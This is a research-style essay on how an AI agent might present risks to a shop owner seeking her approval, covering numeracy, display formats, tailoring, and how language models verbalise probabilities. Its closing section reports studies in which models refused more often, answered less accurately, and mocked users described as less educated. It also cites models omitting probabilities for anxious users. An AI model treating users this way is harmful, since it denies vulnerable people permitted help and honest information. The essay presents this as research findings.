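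*Evidence-based risk communication*, a systematic review of 91 studies, found that people understood treatments more accurately from the **absolute reduction in risk** than from the **relative reduction**, and seemed less likely to be swayed into accepting them. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues give the example of breast-cancer screening, where a claimed 25% reduction in deaths from breast cancer means that 3 women in 1,000 die of it instead of 4.

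*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 studies of how people react when they compare probabilities. According to Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker's summary, relative figures have more effect on how well people think a treatment works and on what they intend to do, while absolute figures lead to more accurate calculations. A relative figure may suit a campaign, but an agent that wants informed approval should use absolute figures.

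The number needed to treat is how many people must have a treatment for one to benefit. The earlier calculation that the owner would close the shop 50 times to save one day's orders is the same kind of figure. The review of 91 studies found that this format reduced understanding. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes research in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial regardless of the number needed to treat.

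Stating a risk as **"1 in N"** makes it seem larger than stating it as a percentage or as a frequency out of 100. In the second review by Ancker and colleagues, 16 findings showed this effect and 6 did not, and the reviewers graded the evidence as strong. Bonner and colleagues call the effect small but consistent, and report that it seems no more common among people with low numeracy. Avoiding "1 in N" should therefore give everyone a fairer impression of a risk without narrowing the gap between more and less numerate people. It may narrow the gap when people compare two risks, because many less numerate people misjudge which "1 in N" is larger.

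Some evidence supports showing **fewer numbers at once**. The CDC describes a study in which women choosing between cancer therapies understood the risks better when they considered the choices one at a time than when they saw them all together. Considering them one at a time also made less numerate women more sensitive to how much each therapy would reduce their risk. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues cite further studies in which people understood more after researchers removed irrelevant options or redundant statistics. Removing decimals may also help, since Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that people remember 10% more easily than 9.966%.

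An **evaluative label** is a word, such as "poor" or "excellent", that describes how good or bad a number is. Bonner and colleagues report that these labels led people to use quality-of-care figures more, and led less numerate people to rely less on irrelevant moods. Ancker and colleagues found three studies on whether labels help people put a risk in the right category, and graded the evidence for a benefit as weak.

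Labels suit numbers that can be judged against an agreed standard. A doctor can call a blood test "abnormal" because medicine has a standard for normal results. But there is no standard for how much risk to a day's orders a shop should accept. The agent is asking the owner to decide that, and calling 3% "low" would make the decision for them. Bonner and colleagues also warn that labels can lead people to choose against their own values.

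**Words** such as "common" or "rare" are poor substitutes for numbers. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten trials and found that people thought side effects were more likely when they read verbal descriptions than when they read figures. It is less clear whether adding words to a number helps. Ancker and colleagues found one credible study in which the added words made questions about the risk easier to answer, but Bonner and colleagues warn that the combination may lead people to overestimate the risk.

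The two teams disagree about whether **percentages and frequencies** make a risk seem equally large. Bonner and colleagues report that "10 in 100" can seem a bigger risk than "10%", especially to less numerate people, as in the experiment about Mr Jones. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence, from six findings, that the risk seems equally large in both formats. Both teams could be right if the difference exists only among less numerate people and is too small to show up in an average. But the evidence from the Mr Jones experiment is weak, so the effect may not be real.

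In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,520 people in Britain and recommend giving the risk of death mainly as a percentage, with a frequency out of 10,000 beside it. The frequency makes the risk seem larger, which is meant to balance the impression the percentage gives, though most of the effects they found were small. Bonner and colleagues see no advantage in combining the two formats. For risks as large as the shop's, giving each number twice would probably clutter the message more than it would balance it.

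### A default request for the shop owner

The agent could put most of this advice into one short request:

| | Quick update | Slow update |
|---|---|---|
| Out of every 100 updates, how many lose a whole day's orders | 3 | 1 |
| How long the shop has to close | Not at all | 4 hours |

*If you did 100 updates, the slow one would lose 2 fewer days of orders than the quick one.*

Below the table, the agent could show two static grids of 100 squares, one with 3 coloured squares and the other with 1, grouped in the same corner of each grid. The plain squares show the 97 and 99 updates that go well, so the table doesn't need another row for them. Squares seem better than human figures here because each one stands for an update.

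The table uses frequencies rather than percentages because they match the squares and make clear what the 100 refers to. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a patient who hears that a drug carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. She might think she will have trouble in 30% of her own sexual encounters, when the figure refers to the share of patients affected. Similarly, an owner who reads "a 3% chance of losing a day's orders" could think she will lose 3% of a day's orders, a loss too small to justify closing the shop. Percentages would also be defensible, because Bonner and colleagues think single numbers are easier to compare.

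The last line of the request does the maths for the reader, which is another of their recommendations. This line is probably the part most likely to narrow the gap, because a less numerate owner might miss that step. A more numerate owner loses nothing by reading it. The request leaves out "unlikely", "low risk" and "three times the risk", and it doesn't recommend either update.

Researchers have tested most of these features separately, on medical decisions. Nobody seems to have tested them together in an agent's request, and they could work less well combined than alone if the grids distract from the table.

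If the agent is asking for permission to run every monthly update for a year, it should replace these figures with the yearly ones worked out earlier. The top row would then count shops instead of updates, showing how many out of every 100 would lose at least one day's orders over the year.

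## Does matching the format to the person improve understanding?

The default request gives every shop owner the same table and the same two grids. An agent could instead try format matching, which means choosing each person's format based on a measured or inferred skill.

In 2012, when they published the Berlin Numeracy Test, Cokely and colleagues proposed matching risk information to a person's numeracy. Patients in a waiting room, or new employees choosing their benefits, would answer a couple of questions on a tablet, and a doctor or adviser would use the result to decide at what level to discuss the risks. Someone diagnosed with a disease could read an online brochure that adjusted to their risk literacy. The researchers also thought a test could provide evidence that a person taking out a loan or having elective surgery was numerate enough to understand the risks as presented.

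They added that most people can understand visual aids and natural frequencies, and recommended using them when practical. If one simple format works well for nearly everyone, testing a person's numeracy to choose a format can't add much.

### When matching can help

Matching beats one good format only if different people do best with different formats. Suppose half of an agent's users are skilled at reading graphs and half are not, and that these invented shares of each group understand a risk correctly:

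| | Graphs | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill readers | 80% | 70% |
| Low-skill readers | 55% | 65% |
| Average | 67.5% | 67.5% |

An agent that gave everyone the same format would average 67.5% with either one. If it could sort people perfectly, it would give graphs to the high-skill readers and numbers to the others, and the average would rise to (80 + 65) ÷ 2 = 72.5%. Now suppose it puts only 75% of each group in the right category:

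- High-skill readers: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 70% = 77.5%
- Low-skill readers: 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 55% = 62.5%
- Average: 70%

Sorting errors have halved the gain, from 5 points to 2.5. If the agent sorted people by tossing a coin, the gain would be zero.

Perfect matching raises average comprehension over giving everyone numbers, but only high-skill readers benefit. Low-skill readers score 65% either way, so the comprehension gap grows from 5 points to 15. If only 75% of readers are sorted correctly, low-skill readers do worse than if everyone got numbers, because a quarter of them receive graphs by mistake. An agent that cared most about its least skilled users would do better to give everyone numbers.

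In a second invented case, graphs help everyone, but they help low-skill readers more:

| | Graphs | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill readers | 80% | 75% |
| Low-skill readers | 65% | 45% |
| Average | 72.5% | 60% |

Skill clearly affects how much a person gains from graphs, but matching the format to skill doesn't help, because everyone should get graphs. Matching could even do harm, because an agent that gave numbers to people with poor graph skills, on the theory that they shouldn't have to read graphs, would lower the average to 62.5%.

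The case for matching formats to people depends on a crossover, in which the format that is best for one group is worse for the other. In much of the evidence, the same format helps both more and less numerate people. Icon arrays, for example, reduced errors about the invented drug Estatin in both groups. Cokely and colleagues cite Chapman and Liu's blood-test experiment to argue that no single format suits everyone, but natural frequencies helped both groups in that experiment, so it gives no reason to offer anyone percentages.

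### Evidence of a crossover

Gaissmaier, Wegwarth and colleagues (2012), in *Numbers Can Be Worth a Thousand Pictures*, found a benefit from matching the format to the person. They gave 275 people in Germany a printed sheet about either the benefits and side effects of three painkillers or the effect of smoking on the risk of dying from several diseases. Some sheets had only numbers, such as "4 out of 10". Others showed the same figures as graphs, which ranged from abstract shapes to rows of photographs. People answered questions with the sheet in front of them and again from memory about half an hour later. After two weeks, 215 of them took the memory test again.

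People with high graph literacy understood and remembered more from graphs, while people with low graph literacy did better with numbers (p = 0.04). Whether the graphs used photographs of people or simple shapes made no detectable difference.

The result is less certain than it sounds. Judging from the statistics, only 30 of the 215 people in the main analysis saw numbers alone. Among those 30, people with low graph literacy did better than those with high graph literacy, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). It is hard to see why skill with graphs would make someone worse at reading "4 out of 10", so chance may have exaggerated the crossover.

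The "low" group was also fairly skilled. Its members answered 75% of the graph-literacy questions correctly on average, slightly above the 72% in a national German sample. The study therefore can't show what happens to people who struggle with any graph.

A later experiment found a similar pattern. Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023), in *The Lure of Beauty*, gave the painkiller information to 160 students at the University of Granada, as either numbers or graphs. They tested the students' knowledge with the information in view and again from memory after a two-hour break. The first two rows below give the average scores, and the other two show what matching would achieve if the groups were the same size:

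| | Low graph literacy | High graph literacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets numbers | 76.2% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Everyone gets graphs | 66.7% | 77.4% | 72.1% |
| Perfect matching | 76.2% | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Matching with 75% correct sorting | 73.8% | 75.6% | 74.7% |

Perfect matching would score 3.6 points higher than giving everyone numbers, and matching with 75% correct sorting would score about 1.5 points higher. But the averages imply that about 70% of the students were in the low group. With that mix, 75% correct sorting would score almost exactly the same as giving everyone numbers.

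Even these gains may be overestimates. Students with low graph literacy clearly did better with numbers (p < 0.001), but the advantage of graphs for the other students was not statistically reliable (p = 0.18). If those students do equally well with both formats, giving everyone numbers would work as well as matching. Half of the students also chose their own format, so the comparisons aren't purely between randomly assigned groups.

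### Sorting people by the right skill

Both experiments divided people by graph literacy and adjusted for numeracy. An agent that tested numeracy instead, as Cokely and colleagues proposed, would sort people by graph literacy less accurately. The two scores correlated at 0.40 in the German study and 0.25 in the Spanish one. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 63% of people in the German study and 58% in the Spanish one would fall in the same half on both tests, compared with 50% by chance.

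Testing graph literacy directly works better but takes time. Judging by the reliability of the two graph-literacy tests, the four-question version would probably put about 70% of people in the correct half, and the full 13-question version about 83%. The full version took people in the German national sample nine minutes on average. Few shop owners would take a nine-minute test so that an agent could choose between a table and a grid, especially for a gain of a few points.

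A larger experiment, reported in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* (2023), gives a more complicated picture of which skill matters. Tiede and Gaissmaier showed 665 Americans how many patients out of 100 each of six invented multiple sclerosis drugs helped, and how many had side effects. Some people saw numbers, some saw icon arrays, and some saw a mixture. They then chose a drug and answered eight questions about the figures. Two of the drugs were better choices than the rest, because each beat two others on benefits or side effects without being worse on either.

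Graph literacy didn't significantly change which format led to better choices. This is only weak evidence against the earlier crossover, because the researchers used the unreliable four-question test.

Numeracy did matter when people saw numbers and had no time limit. Each extra point on a seven-point numeracy test multiplied their odds of choosing one of the two best drugs by about 1.9. When people saw icon arrays, numeracy had almost no effect on their choices. The two formats did about equally well at average numeracy, so the statistical model implies that less numerate people chose better with icon arrays and more numerate people chose better with numbers. An AI could use a difference like this to choose a format for each person. But the researchers hadn't predicted the result, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because they tested many combinations of skill, format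 and time pressure, some of which would probably look significant by chance.

### Effort and mixed displays

Icon arrays also took more work to read. With no time limit, people spent roughly a third longer choosing a drug when they saw icon arrays instead of numbers, and more than 50% longer on each question about the figures. Their accuracy on those questions was also about 9 percentage points lower.

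People might have spent longer on the pictures because they found them more interesting. To check, Tiede and Gaissmaier limited some participants to 15 to 30 seconds per question, roughly the median time in a pilot study. The limit reduced knowledge by about 15 points more with icon arrays than with numbers, so people apparently needed some of the extra time to understand the pictures.

These people saw twelve icon arrays, two for each drug. The researchers note that most studies showing a benefit from icon arrays used only one, and other studies that used several found no benefit. The shop's request has two small grids with a few coloured squares each, so it should be much easier to read. But an agent that presented six options could overload its owner.

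People made the worst choices with the mixed display, which showed three drugs in numbers and three as icon arrays, assigning the formats at random. In the model, the odds of choosing one of the best drugs were about five times as high with numbers throughout, and four times as high with icon arrays throughout, as with the mixed display. People who saw the mixed display also favoured the drugs shown as icon arrays, with a 65% chance of choosing one after the researchers allowed for whether the choice was correct.

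Another group saw the same mixed display but first had to type in the number that each icon array showed. They got 91% of these right on average, so the problem wasn't that people couldn't read the icon arrays. After this step, their choices were about as good as those of people who saw a single format, but their answers to the questions about the figures did not improve. As with Emily's exam marks, people often didn't make the conversion unless prompted.

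If the shop's agent showed the slow update as a grid and the quick one as "3 in 100", the owner might lean towards the slow update because it had a picture, even though both figures were correct. So an agent that matches formats to people needs to use the chosen format for every option in a request.

### Letting people choose for themselves

People may know which format they understand best, so an agent could let them choose instead of testing them. Gaissmaier and colleagues considered their 2012 results somewhat encouraging on this point. People with low graph literacy rated numbers as easier to understand and use than graphs, while people with high graph literacy rated them the other way around, and these ratings were consistent with how each group performed. But both groups found graphs more attractive, so the researchers worried that people with low graph literacy would choose graphs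 anyway.

*The Lure of Beauty* let half of its 160 students choose between graphs and numbers after seeing a brief example of each, and assigned the other half a format at random. Of the 80 who chose, 50 (62.5%) took the graphs. They averaged 82% on graph literacy and 81% on numeracy, while those who took the numbers averaged 83% on both. This suggests that the students weren't choosing by skill, since those who took the graphs should then have had clearly higher graph literacy.

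Choosing didn't improve knowledge overall:

| | Chose a format | Assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Gist, such as which drug had the fewest side effects | 76.5% | 79.6% |
| Exact figures | 67.0% | 61.9% |

The improvement on exact figures was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.014), but the evidence for a benefit specific to exact figures weakened when the researchers treated numeracy differently in the model. They concluded that the improvement was too small to justify offering patients a choice of format to improve their understanding.

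However, the overall result doesn't rule out a useful gain. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Based on the averages given earlier, students would have beaten random assignment by only about 4 points even if they had all picked the format that suited their graph literacy, and the study would have had roughly an even chance of detecting that. The students' choices had little to do with their skill, which is stronger evidence against letting people choose.

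Attractiveness seems a more likely motive. Students who chose their format rated it more attractive than students who had no choice did, although people also tend to like things more once they have chosen them. Students who chose graphs also found them more accessible, but accessibility ratings were almost unrelated to how much the students knew. An owner who tells her agent that the grids are clearer may just like them more.

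The students averaged 81% for graph literacy, compared with about 72% in national samples from Germany and the United States, and a third of them had perfect numeracy scores. A group with a wider range of skill might include some people who notice which format suits them. The students' choice of format also had no consequences for them, and people facing a real decision might choose more carefully.

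Earlier studies disagree on whether people understand their preferred format better than others. Gaissmaier and colleagues cite four that found no benefit and two that found one. Barnes, Hanoch and colleagues (2016), in *Tailoring risk communication to improve comprehension*, surveyed 361 women at high risk of breast cancer. They asked each woman which of five formats would be clearest and then tested her on all five. A woman's first choice was not linked to how well she understood the risks. Women who preferred graphs understood graphs less well than numbers, while women who preferred numbers understood both equally well.

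Less numerate women in that survey were more likely to prefer graphs, so following their preferences would tend to give them the format they understood less well. Women who understood the risks poorly were also more likely to change their preference after trying all five formats. *A Tailored Approach to Risk Communication in Decision Aids* (Ozanne, Miron-Shatz and Hanoch, 2014) examines tailoring to the "informed preferences" women had after trying the formats. An agent that makes many requests could let its owner try several formats first, though she might still settle on the one she likes best.

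The most favourable result comes from a study of real patients, *Do Preferred Risk Formats Lead to Better Understanding?* (Henneman, van Asperen and colleagues, 2020), which followed women with a family history of breast cancer at three Dutch clinics. Each woman learned her own lifetime risk in one of five formats. Two weeks later, 91% of those who had received their preferred format estimated their risk accurately, compared with 82% of the others.

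But the researchers asked about preferences only at the two-week follow-up. Women who had understood their risk may have come to prefer the format they had learned it from, and the women tended to prefer what they had already seen. For example, 32% of those who had received icon arrays preferred numbers with a graph, compared with 7% of those who hadn't. The trial can't separate the effect of getting a preferred format on understanding from the reverse effect.

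In the Dutch trial, the women with the least education were the least likely to prefer numbers with a graph. This seems to conflict with the finding by Barnes and colleagues that less numerate women tended to prefer graphs. Education and numeracy are different, but the contrast is another reason not to infer someone's numeracy from the format she asks for.

### Giving everyone numbers and a graph

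An agent could avoid sorting people by giving everyone both formats, as the shop's default request does. In the first invented case, this would reach the full 72.5% if every reader used the format she understood better. That is doubtful, since readers with low graph literacy may be drawn to the more attractive picture.

The clinical trial by Henneman and colleagues included a fairly direct test. Some women received their lifetime risk as a frequency, such as 25 out of 100, and others received the same frequency with an icon array. Two further groups also learned their risk over the next ten years, again with or without icon arrays. The table shows how many accurately estimated their lifetime risk:

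| | Numbers only | Numbers and icon array |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk | 88% | 90% |
| Lifetime and ten-year risk | 82% | 81% |

Adding the pictures made almost no difference. The task was easy, however, because an estimate counted as accurate if it fell in the right ten-point band, such as 20% to 30%. Every woman had also just heard her risk as a percentage in a standard counselling session. So many estimates were accurate that the pictures could do little to improve accuracy.

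Where pictures do help, the benefit depends on graph literacy. Gaissmaier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding graphs to numbers helped only people with high graph literacy. *Individual Differences in Graph Literacy* (Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues, 2012) found that icon arrays improved accuracy and confidence more often among people with high graph literacy than among those with low. The pattern was the same whether people were told the chance of dying or the chance of surviving. This is closer to the second invented case than the first, because a picture that helps some readers and leaves the rest no worse off is worth including for everyone.

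The main risk is overload. A quality standard for patient decision aids recommends explaining probabilities in more than one way, but the 2012 paper warns that this could give patients too much to take in, and suggests printing a table of numbers on the front of a leaflet and the graphs on the back. An agent could do something similar by showing the shop owner the table first and letting her open the grids if she wants them. Even if she chose badly, she would still have the numbers.

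Giving both formats avoids the problem with the mixed display, because the owner sees a number and a grid for each update and can compare the updates in the same format.

### Recent trials

No trial published between 2024 and 2026 seems to have measured people's skills, given each person a risk format suited to those skills, and compared the results with those from giving everyone the same good format. Recent studies address parts of the question.

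van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024), in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, looked at health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information. They asked women without breast cancer to imagine that they had it and showed them survival rates for three treatment options. Each woman saw a well-designed block of text with numbers, a bar graph or an icon array. The researchers expected the pictures to help, particularly women with low health literacy, but the format affected neither women's grasp of the gist nor their knowledge of the exact figures. Women with higher health literacy understood the gist better, and none of the formats removed that difference.

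If those results hold, matching these formats to people's health literacy would not improve understanding. But the researchers measured health literacy with only three self-ratings, and the results don't rule out a benefit from matching formats to graph literacy.

Their second experiment tested ways of presenting side effects. When women saw a visual display of the probabilities without a description of the side effects, those with lower health literacy felt better informed than those with higher health literacy. People can feel informed without understanding, so an agent that chose formats by how satisfied people were could choose the wrong one.

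*How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a British survey of 858 people, randomly assigned each person one of seven formats for risks around birth. These included icon arrays of 10 or 100 people, bar charts, pie charts and words. People understood all the formats. But 70% answered every numeracy question correctly, so the survey included relatively few of the people whom matching is meant to help.

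The recent study closest to an AI agent is *ReLay* (2026), which compared static health summaries written by experts with interactive ones that a language model personalised to the reader. People understood the personalised summaries better and rated them more highly, but the study also found a risk that the model would invent facts or reinforce a reader's biases. The model adapted the wording and level of detail to what each reader knew and wanted to know, rather than choosing between formats for a probability. The improvement may also have come partly from the chance to ask questions, which an agent could offer every owner without testing anyone.

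A trial of matching would need to be large. It would have to compare matching with giving everyone the best single format, since beating a poor format would prove little. In the first invented case, sorting 75% of people correctly gained 2.5 points. Individual scores in *The Lure of Beauty* had a standard deviation of about 14 points. With that much variation, a trial would need around 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gain.

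## Should an AI adapt risk information to the numeracy of the person it serves?

Until someone runs such a trial, an agent can't rely on evidence that matching works. Still, people adapt their explanations to one another all the time, and it would seem odd for an AI to explain a 3% risk in exactly the same way to a retired actuary and to someone who has always dreaded percentages. The argument for adapting has five premises:

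1. A principal's approval guides the agent only if she understood the risk.
2. Whether she understands it depends on both the format and the person.
3. The agent can tell which format suits her.
4. The agent can state the risk accurately in that format.
5. Adapting gains more than one good default would, after counting its costs.

The premise about approval is close to right, but some decisions need less understanding than others. Suppose the slow update closed the shop for ten seconds instead of four hours. Nearly any owner would choose it, whether she thought it saved 2 days of orders or 20 days of orders per 100 updates. An agent can therefore reserve extra care for requests where a likely misreading would change the person's answer.

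The premise about format and person is also true, but the same format often suits everyone. So far, the argument supports only explaining risks well. It supports explaining them differently to different people only if an agent can sort people correctly by numeracy, stay accurate and do better than a good default.

An agent could deal with its uncertainty about the owner in four ways:

- **One default:** give everyone the same request.
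- **Asking:** ask her what she knows, what she prefers or what she has understood.
- **A short test:** give her a few numeracy questions once and keep the score.
- **Silent inference:** guess her skill from her messages, typing or profile without telling her.

### Guessing skill from conversation

Recent studies of what language models can infer about their users deal with expertise in a subject, which is only loosely related to numeracy. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave models questions from collections of exam problems and had them judge whether the person asking was a novice, an expert or at one of three levels in between. Given only the question, the models were right 16% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "unknown" in 83% of cases, which was probably the best answer available.

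The models could hardly have done better, because the exam problems weren't written by the people whose expertise they were judging, so the wording held no clue to it. The result suggests that models may misjudge people who paste in a question from elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much someone's own writing reveals about their expertise.

Cao and Huang then built a system that asks the person about the subject before answering. After an average of 1.2 rounds of questions, it identified the right level for human participants 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. However, the participants were acting out levels the researchers had assigned them, using a list of the concepts that someone at each level would know. Real people have odd gaps in their knowledge and may not want to reveal them. Cao and Huang also noticed that questions above a person's level tended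 to frustrate them, while people tolerated easy ones.

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, used people's own words. Forty students, with an average age of 23, researched tasks in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot that recorded what they typed and the timing of each keystroke. They rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 for each of 1,270 queries, and a language model tried to guess the ratings:

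| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.60 |
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Text and typing | 0.40 |

The best earlier method was a weak baseline, which makes the new system's improvement over it look dramatic. Just over half of the ratings were "novice", so a program that always guessed "novice" would be off by only 0.95 levels on average across the whole set. The new system also had a large advantage because its instructions included ten other queries from the same student, each with the student's own rating. It did worse when the examples came from other people, as they would for an agent that has just met its principal.

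Sixteen of the students later compared answers written with and without this information. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction was 3.59 for ordinary answers, 3.98 for answers adapted to the guessed level and 4.01 for answers adapted to the level they had reported. Adapting to the guess therefore satisfied them almost as much as adapting to their own ratings, but these scores don't measure whether they understood more.

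Numeracy may be harder to guess than expertise. Someone who knows chemistry uses its vocabulary, but the shop owner could send her agent messages for months without mentioning a probability. The agent would more easily notice her spelling and grammar, but those are better evidence of her schooling and first language than of her skill with percentages.

Even a fairly accurate guess would mislabel many people. Suppose an agent correctly sorts 75% of people with low numeracy and 75% of everyone else, which is a generous assumption. About a quarter of adults in the OECD's survey have low numeracy, so out of 400 people:

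- 100 have low numeracy, and the agent labels 75 of them correctly and misses 25
- 300 don't have it, and the agent wrongly labels 75 of them

So half of the 150 people labelled as having low numeracy would not have it, and the agent could not tell which ones.

### Turning probabilities into words

The agent must state the risk accurately in whatever format it chooses. Two studies from 2026 suggest that it is risky to have language models replace numbers with plain words for people who dislike numbers, even though the models are good at rephrasing.

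Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 imaginary predictions, covering ten likelihoods from 5% to 95% and ten degrees of certainty. Each prediction was a set of 100 estimates of the same risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a catastrophic flood next year. The model picked one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the prediction's certainty. They did this for floods, cancer, drug allergies, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the northern lights.

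They scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it reserved stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for using only a few of the phrases. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 for likelihood. Two versions of Qwen3 scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the rest scored lower. Most of the nine models were small, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current agent would do.

The models were much worse at describing certainty than likelihood. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40, because nearly all of them used phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the figures. When the researchers defined uncertainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. Giving the models the exact likelihood and degree of certainty did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the phrase rather than reading the data.

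Even GPT-5.4's phrases lose information. It had seven phrases for ten likelihoods, so it must have used the same phrase for some risks at least 10 percentage points apart. The shop's two risks differ by only 2 points, so the same phrase could describe both.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, looked at the opposite task. They asked 19 models to rate each of 11 expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with the averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models rated the two words about 5 points higher on average.

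If an agent reads "unlikely" as a higher probability than its owner does, it will understate risks whenever it uses the word. Petridis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that calls side effects unlikely and leaves the patient too reassured. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that all nine of their models tended to choose phrases that overstated the likelihood, as measured against experts' definitions, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. Both results could be right, because choosing a phrase and reading one are different tasks and the two teams used different benchmarks. An owner whose agent says "unlikely" therefore can't know whether the risk is higher or lower than the word suggests to her.

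Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models agree with themselves. A model turned a number into a word or short phrase, and in a separate conversation it turned that phrase back into a number. These are some of the average errors:

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
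| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |

The best models are quite consistent, but an error of 4 or 5 points is more than twice the difference between the shop's two updates. The errors may be smaller near 0%, since the table averages over the whole scale. These errors matter when one program passes a risk to another. For example, if the software's maker describes a failure as "unlikely" and the agent turns that into a percentage for the owner, the percentage will look far more exact than it is.

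An agent can avoid most of these problems by keeping the number. A few lines of code can turn 3% into "3 in 100" or three coloured squares out of 100, and a programmer can check that code once and reuse it. The premise about accuracy therefore holds for numerical formats if code does the conversion, but it is doubtful for phrases. Neither study tested whether models convert correctly between numerical formats.

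The same approach works for the uncertainty that the models described badly. The agent could tell the owner that 3 of the last 100 such updates lost a day's orders, instead of saying "somewhat certain". If updates fail independently, that record is compatible with a true risk of roughly 1% to 8%. A record of 30 failures in 1,000 also gives 3%, but narrows the range to roughly 2% to 4%. A less numerate owner may not work out these ranges, so the agent should calculate them for her when they could change her decision.

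Free text around the number needs more care because a model that writes a new explanation for each person can make a new mistake each time, whereas a developer can thoroughly check a single default request before any owner sees it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite research in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. An agent that did this would leave out the number when a worried person most needed it.

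### How users respond to messages about risk and uncertainty

Experiments on language models' users give little support for adapting risk messages to numeracy, because they examined other traits. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings about using chatbots for health information. The researchers randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual short disclaimer or a set of cards describing specific risks, with examples. Some cards covered health risks in particular, and some sets also explained how language models work.

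The cards lowered average trust in chatbots from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that chance could easily explain). Participants often wrote that they should verify important information, but rarely said how.

Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge of AI with two questions. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered trust most in the group that knew least, and raised confidence only among people who knew more. These results give only weak support for adapting the message to the person. The comparisons were exploratory, two questions measure knowledge very roughly, and confidence is a poor guide to good judgment, since people who know little may become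 less confident because they have learned something.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested displays of a model's uncertainty on 192 Americans with university degrees. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

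| Display | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 67% |
| Score for the whole answer | 62% | 66% |
| Score for each step | 65% | 67% |
| Shading on words | 65% | 73% |

None of the displays made people detectably more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI more often, and scoring each step made them less likely to follow links or search the web. More detail about uncertainty can therefore make people less careful. But the experiment doesn't show that an accurate warning would fail, because the scores came from the model itself, and such scores are often overconfident.

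Neither experiment reports a test of numeracy. The risks also differ from the shop's, because both experiments studied decisions about whether to believe an AI, while the owner has to weigh a stated chance of loss against four hours of closure. The lesson that people need to know what they can do about a risk probably carries over. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked long AI-written answers more efficiently with a tool that ranked the doubtful claims and suggested a response to each than with one that only displayed confidence cues. The shop's request already gives the owner options, showing her two updates and the downside of each.

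### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

An AI that has decided a person is bad with numbers may change more than the format of the information it gives them. The best-known evidence for this comes from older models. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The questions were the same for every biography, so the biography should have made no difference to the answers.

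On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education. On science questions, the drop was clear only for Claude. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated people who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Reading the refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, and in under 1% for the highly educated. Claude explained one refusal by saying that the terms seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

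Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the results are for models from 2024. They acknowledge that most of the biographies, which a language model had written, were caricatures. Real users rarely introduce themselves that way, though an agent with a long memory may collect the same facts.

Later studies have tested parts of the problem on newer models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that newer families of models generally refuse fewer harmless requests, although newer versions of Google's Gemma refuse more. Refusals still varied with the described user, especially with race, gender and religion, but they varied more with the model and the task. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured refusals on political topics. In two Llama models, the user's education changed the refusal rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points, while ideology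 and race changed it by 8 to 17. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no trait changed the rate by more than 5 points. However, refusals on politics are a narrow test, and a model that answers everyone can still give some people worse answers.

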